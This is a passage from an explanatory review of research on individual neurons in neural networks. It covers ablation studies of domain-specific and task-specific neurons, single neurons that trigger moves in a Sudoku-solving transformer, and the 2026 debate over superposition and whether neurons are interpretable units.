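Averaged over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain drop would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning is in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

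Much of the size of these effects also comes from the replacement value, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models tested, ablating language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points with this method, but by 8.5 points with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation. The effects remained specific with all three replacement values. Zero ablation also disables neurons that support a task equally in both versions of a problem, which the original method leaves unchanged, yet it lowered accuracy in other domains by at most about 1 point on average.

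Han and colleagues take their result as evidence that language models develop the same broad divisions as the human brain. The ablations support a division among these tasks, but shared prompt formats could account for part of it. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two worked examples and a question, and most of the arithmetic tasks also look alike. The researchers did check that similar meanings in the prompts don't explain the overlap. They also found that GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else.

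The division is also sharpest among the highest-ranked neurons. Ablating the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 9.

### Different neurons for different examples

A set of neurons can matter for a task on average even if the model doesn't use the same neurons on every example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers listed the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the neurons on at least half of these lists.

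In the median example, only 3.9% of the listed neurons belonged to the task's circuit. When the researchers repeated the analysis with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the figure was 88.6%.

But the few neurons that did recur were important and specific to their task. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. For circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points, because these circuits consist largely of the same feed-forward blocks whatever the task. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, so it is unsurprising that many tasks depend on the same one.

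This is compatible with the 63% to 95% repeatability in the grammar study, which compared two lists, each based on averages over 500 sentence pairs. Such averages can be very stable even when individual sentences vary. The BLiMP sentences also follow templates, which makes them more alike than the examples in most tasks.

The exception was a task in which the models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Ablating the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged. In GPT-2, the well-known mechanism for the task consists of attention heads. If the newer models work similarly, they rely on attention heads for this task rather than on the neurons that attribution selected.

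The neurons a study finds also depend on its attribution method. Two methods applied to the same task produced neuron circuits that shared only 16% of their combined neurons. Both circuits can pass an ablation test, so passing does not guarantee that a study has found the neurons the model mainly uses.

### Single neurons that trigger one move

The clearest large effects of single neurons come from a model with a much narrower task. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one move at a time. Each move places one of nine digits in one of 81 cells, so there are 729 possible moves. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

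They looked in the last feed-forward block for neurons that respond when a cell has only one possible digit left. For each cell and neuron, they compared the neuron's average activation in that situation with its highest average when the cell had any other number of candidates. Almost all the differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had differences well above zero. Each of these neurons responded to only one cell. Of the 81 cells in the grid, 71 had one such neuron and 10 had two.

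To test whether the model relied on its neurons for particular cells, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 positions in which exactly two cells had a single possible digit. They took the neuron (or pair of neurons) for the cell the model was about to fill and set its activation to the mean.

| Move | Change in score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The one whose neuron they ablated | −11.4 | −0.59 |
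| The other forced move | +0.66 | not reported |

This is a very good control because both moves are available on the same board in the same run. General damage to the network would have lowered both scores.

A cell's neuron triggers the move in that cell but does not determine which digit goes there. Before the last feed-forward block, the correct digit already had the highest score of the nine in 98.8% of cases. When the neuron fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell almost equally, so the correct digit still scores highest among them and the cell outscores other cells.

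(The study gives the neuron's direct contribution as 3.00, which looks hard to reconcile with a drop of 11.4. But the 3.00 comes from the neuron's output weights alone. An activation of about 3.8 would multiply it to 11.4, and the 91 neurons were selected for having strong activations.)

An accuracy test that only counted solved puzzles might have missed these neurons. After the ablation, the model's probability shifts to the other forced move, which is also correct, and the model can return to the first cell later. The test could therefore have shown almost no effect for a neuron whose ablation has an 11.4-point effect on one score.

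Single neurons are unusually easy to find in this network for several reasons. They are in the last block, so no later component can compensate for their loss. The task also has a fixed list of 81 cells, and that block has 3,456 neurons to represent them. A general language model has to represent far more, and researchers have no such list to check its neurons against.

### The dispute over neurons as parts

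Ablating a single neuron makes most sense if the neuron is a meaningful part of the network. Many researchers have doubted that individual neurons are meaningful, because they often respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

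Mixing of this kind would make ablation effects hard to interpret. Suppose p is 1 if the subject is plural, q is 1 if the sentence is a question, and two neurons store

    a = p + q
    b = p − q

Later layers recover p as (a + b)/2 and q as (a − b)/2. For a plural statement, a and b are both 1, so the network recovers p = 1 and q = 0. Setting a to zero changes these to p = 0.5 and q = −0.5. The ablation weakens the plural signal without removing it, and also disturbs the signal for questions. To remove number alone, an experimenter would have to change both neurons together.

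Because of this problem, many researchers stopped studying neurons and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into separate features. Several results from 2026 cast doubt on whether that is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a computation takes no more feed-forward neurons than autoencoder features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits, and only slightly more consistent from one example to the next.

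In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the stronger claim that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret, in a network of the same size trained on the same data. If the neurons had mixed features because there were too few of them, a network of the same size should still mix them. This is a good argument about this classifier, but it doesn't settle the question for language models, which have to represent much more.

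Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supply the technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, including a form of ablation. They used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

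This shows that the model needs only a small fraction of these neurons for any one token. It is weak evidence about whether each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron could be rarely active and still respond to several unrelated things. Setting weak activations to zero is also a mild intervention.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. But the number they needed per token went up, by a factor of about twenty in the same family. Someone trying to explain one prediction would have to account for all of those neurons, so the growing number seems more relevant than the shrinking share. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the forum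 user testingthewaters, accepts much of the Goodfire work but points out that researchers want to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tested. A description of a neuron that fits one collection of text may not hold there.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a conclusion close to Cammarata's by looking at a neuron's output instead of its inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can respond to a strange mixture of inputs and still make a consistent contribution, because it always adds the same list of weights, scaled by its activation.

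One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a question asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Much of the dispute is about whether to define the neuron's function by its inputs, which mix computing with religion, or by its output, which is one name. An experimenter who ablated this neuron and tested only questions about the Bible might well have called it a Gospel neuron.

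In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

None of this makes single-unit sweeps more likely to succeed in large models. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Ablating a single neuron can therefore leave the right answer unchanged even when that neuron has a clear meaning and contributes to the answer.
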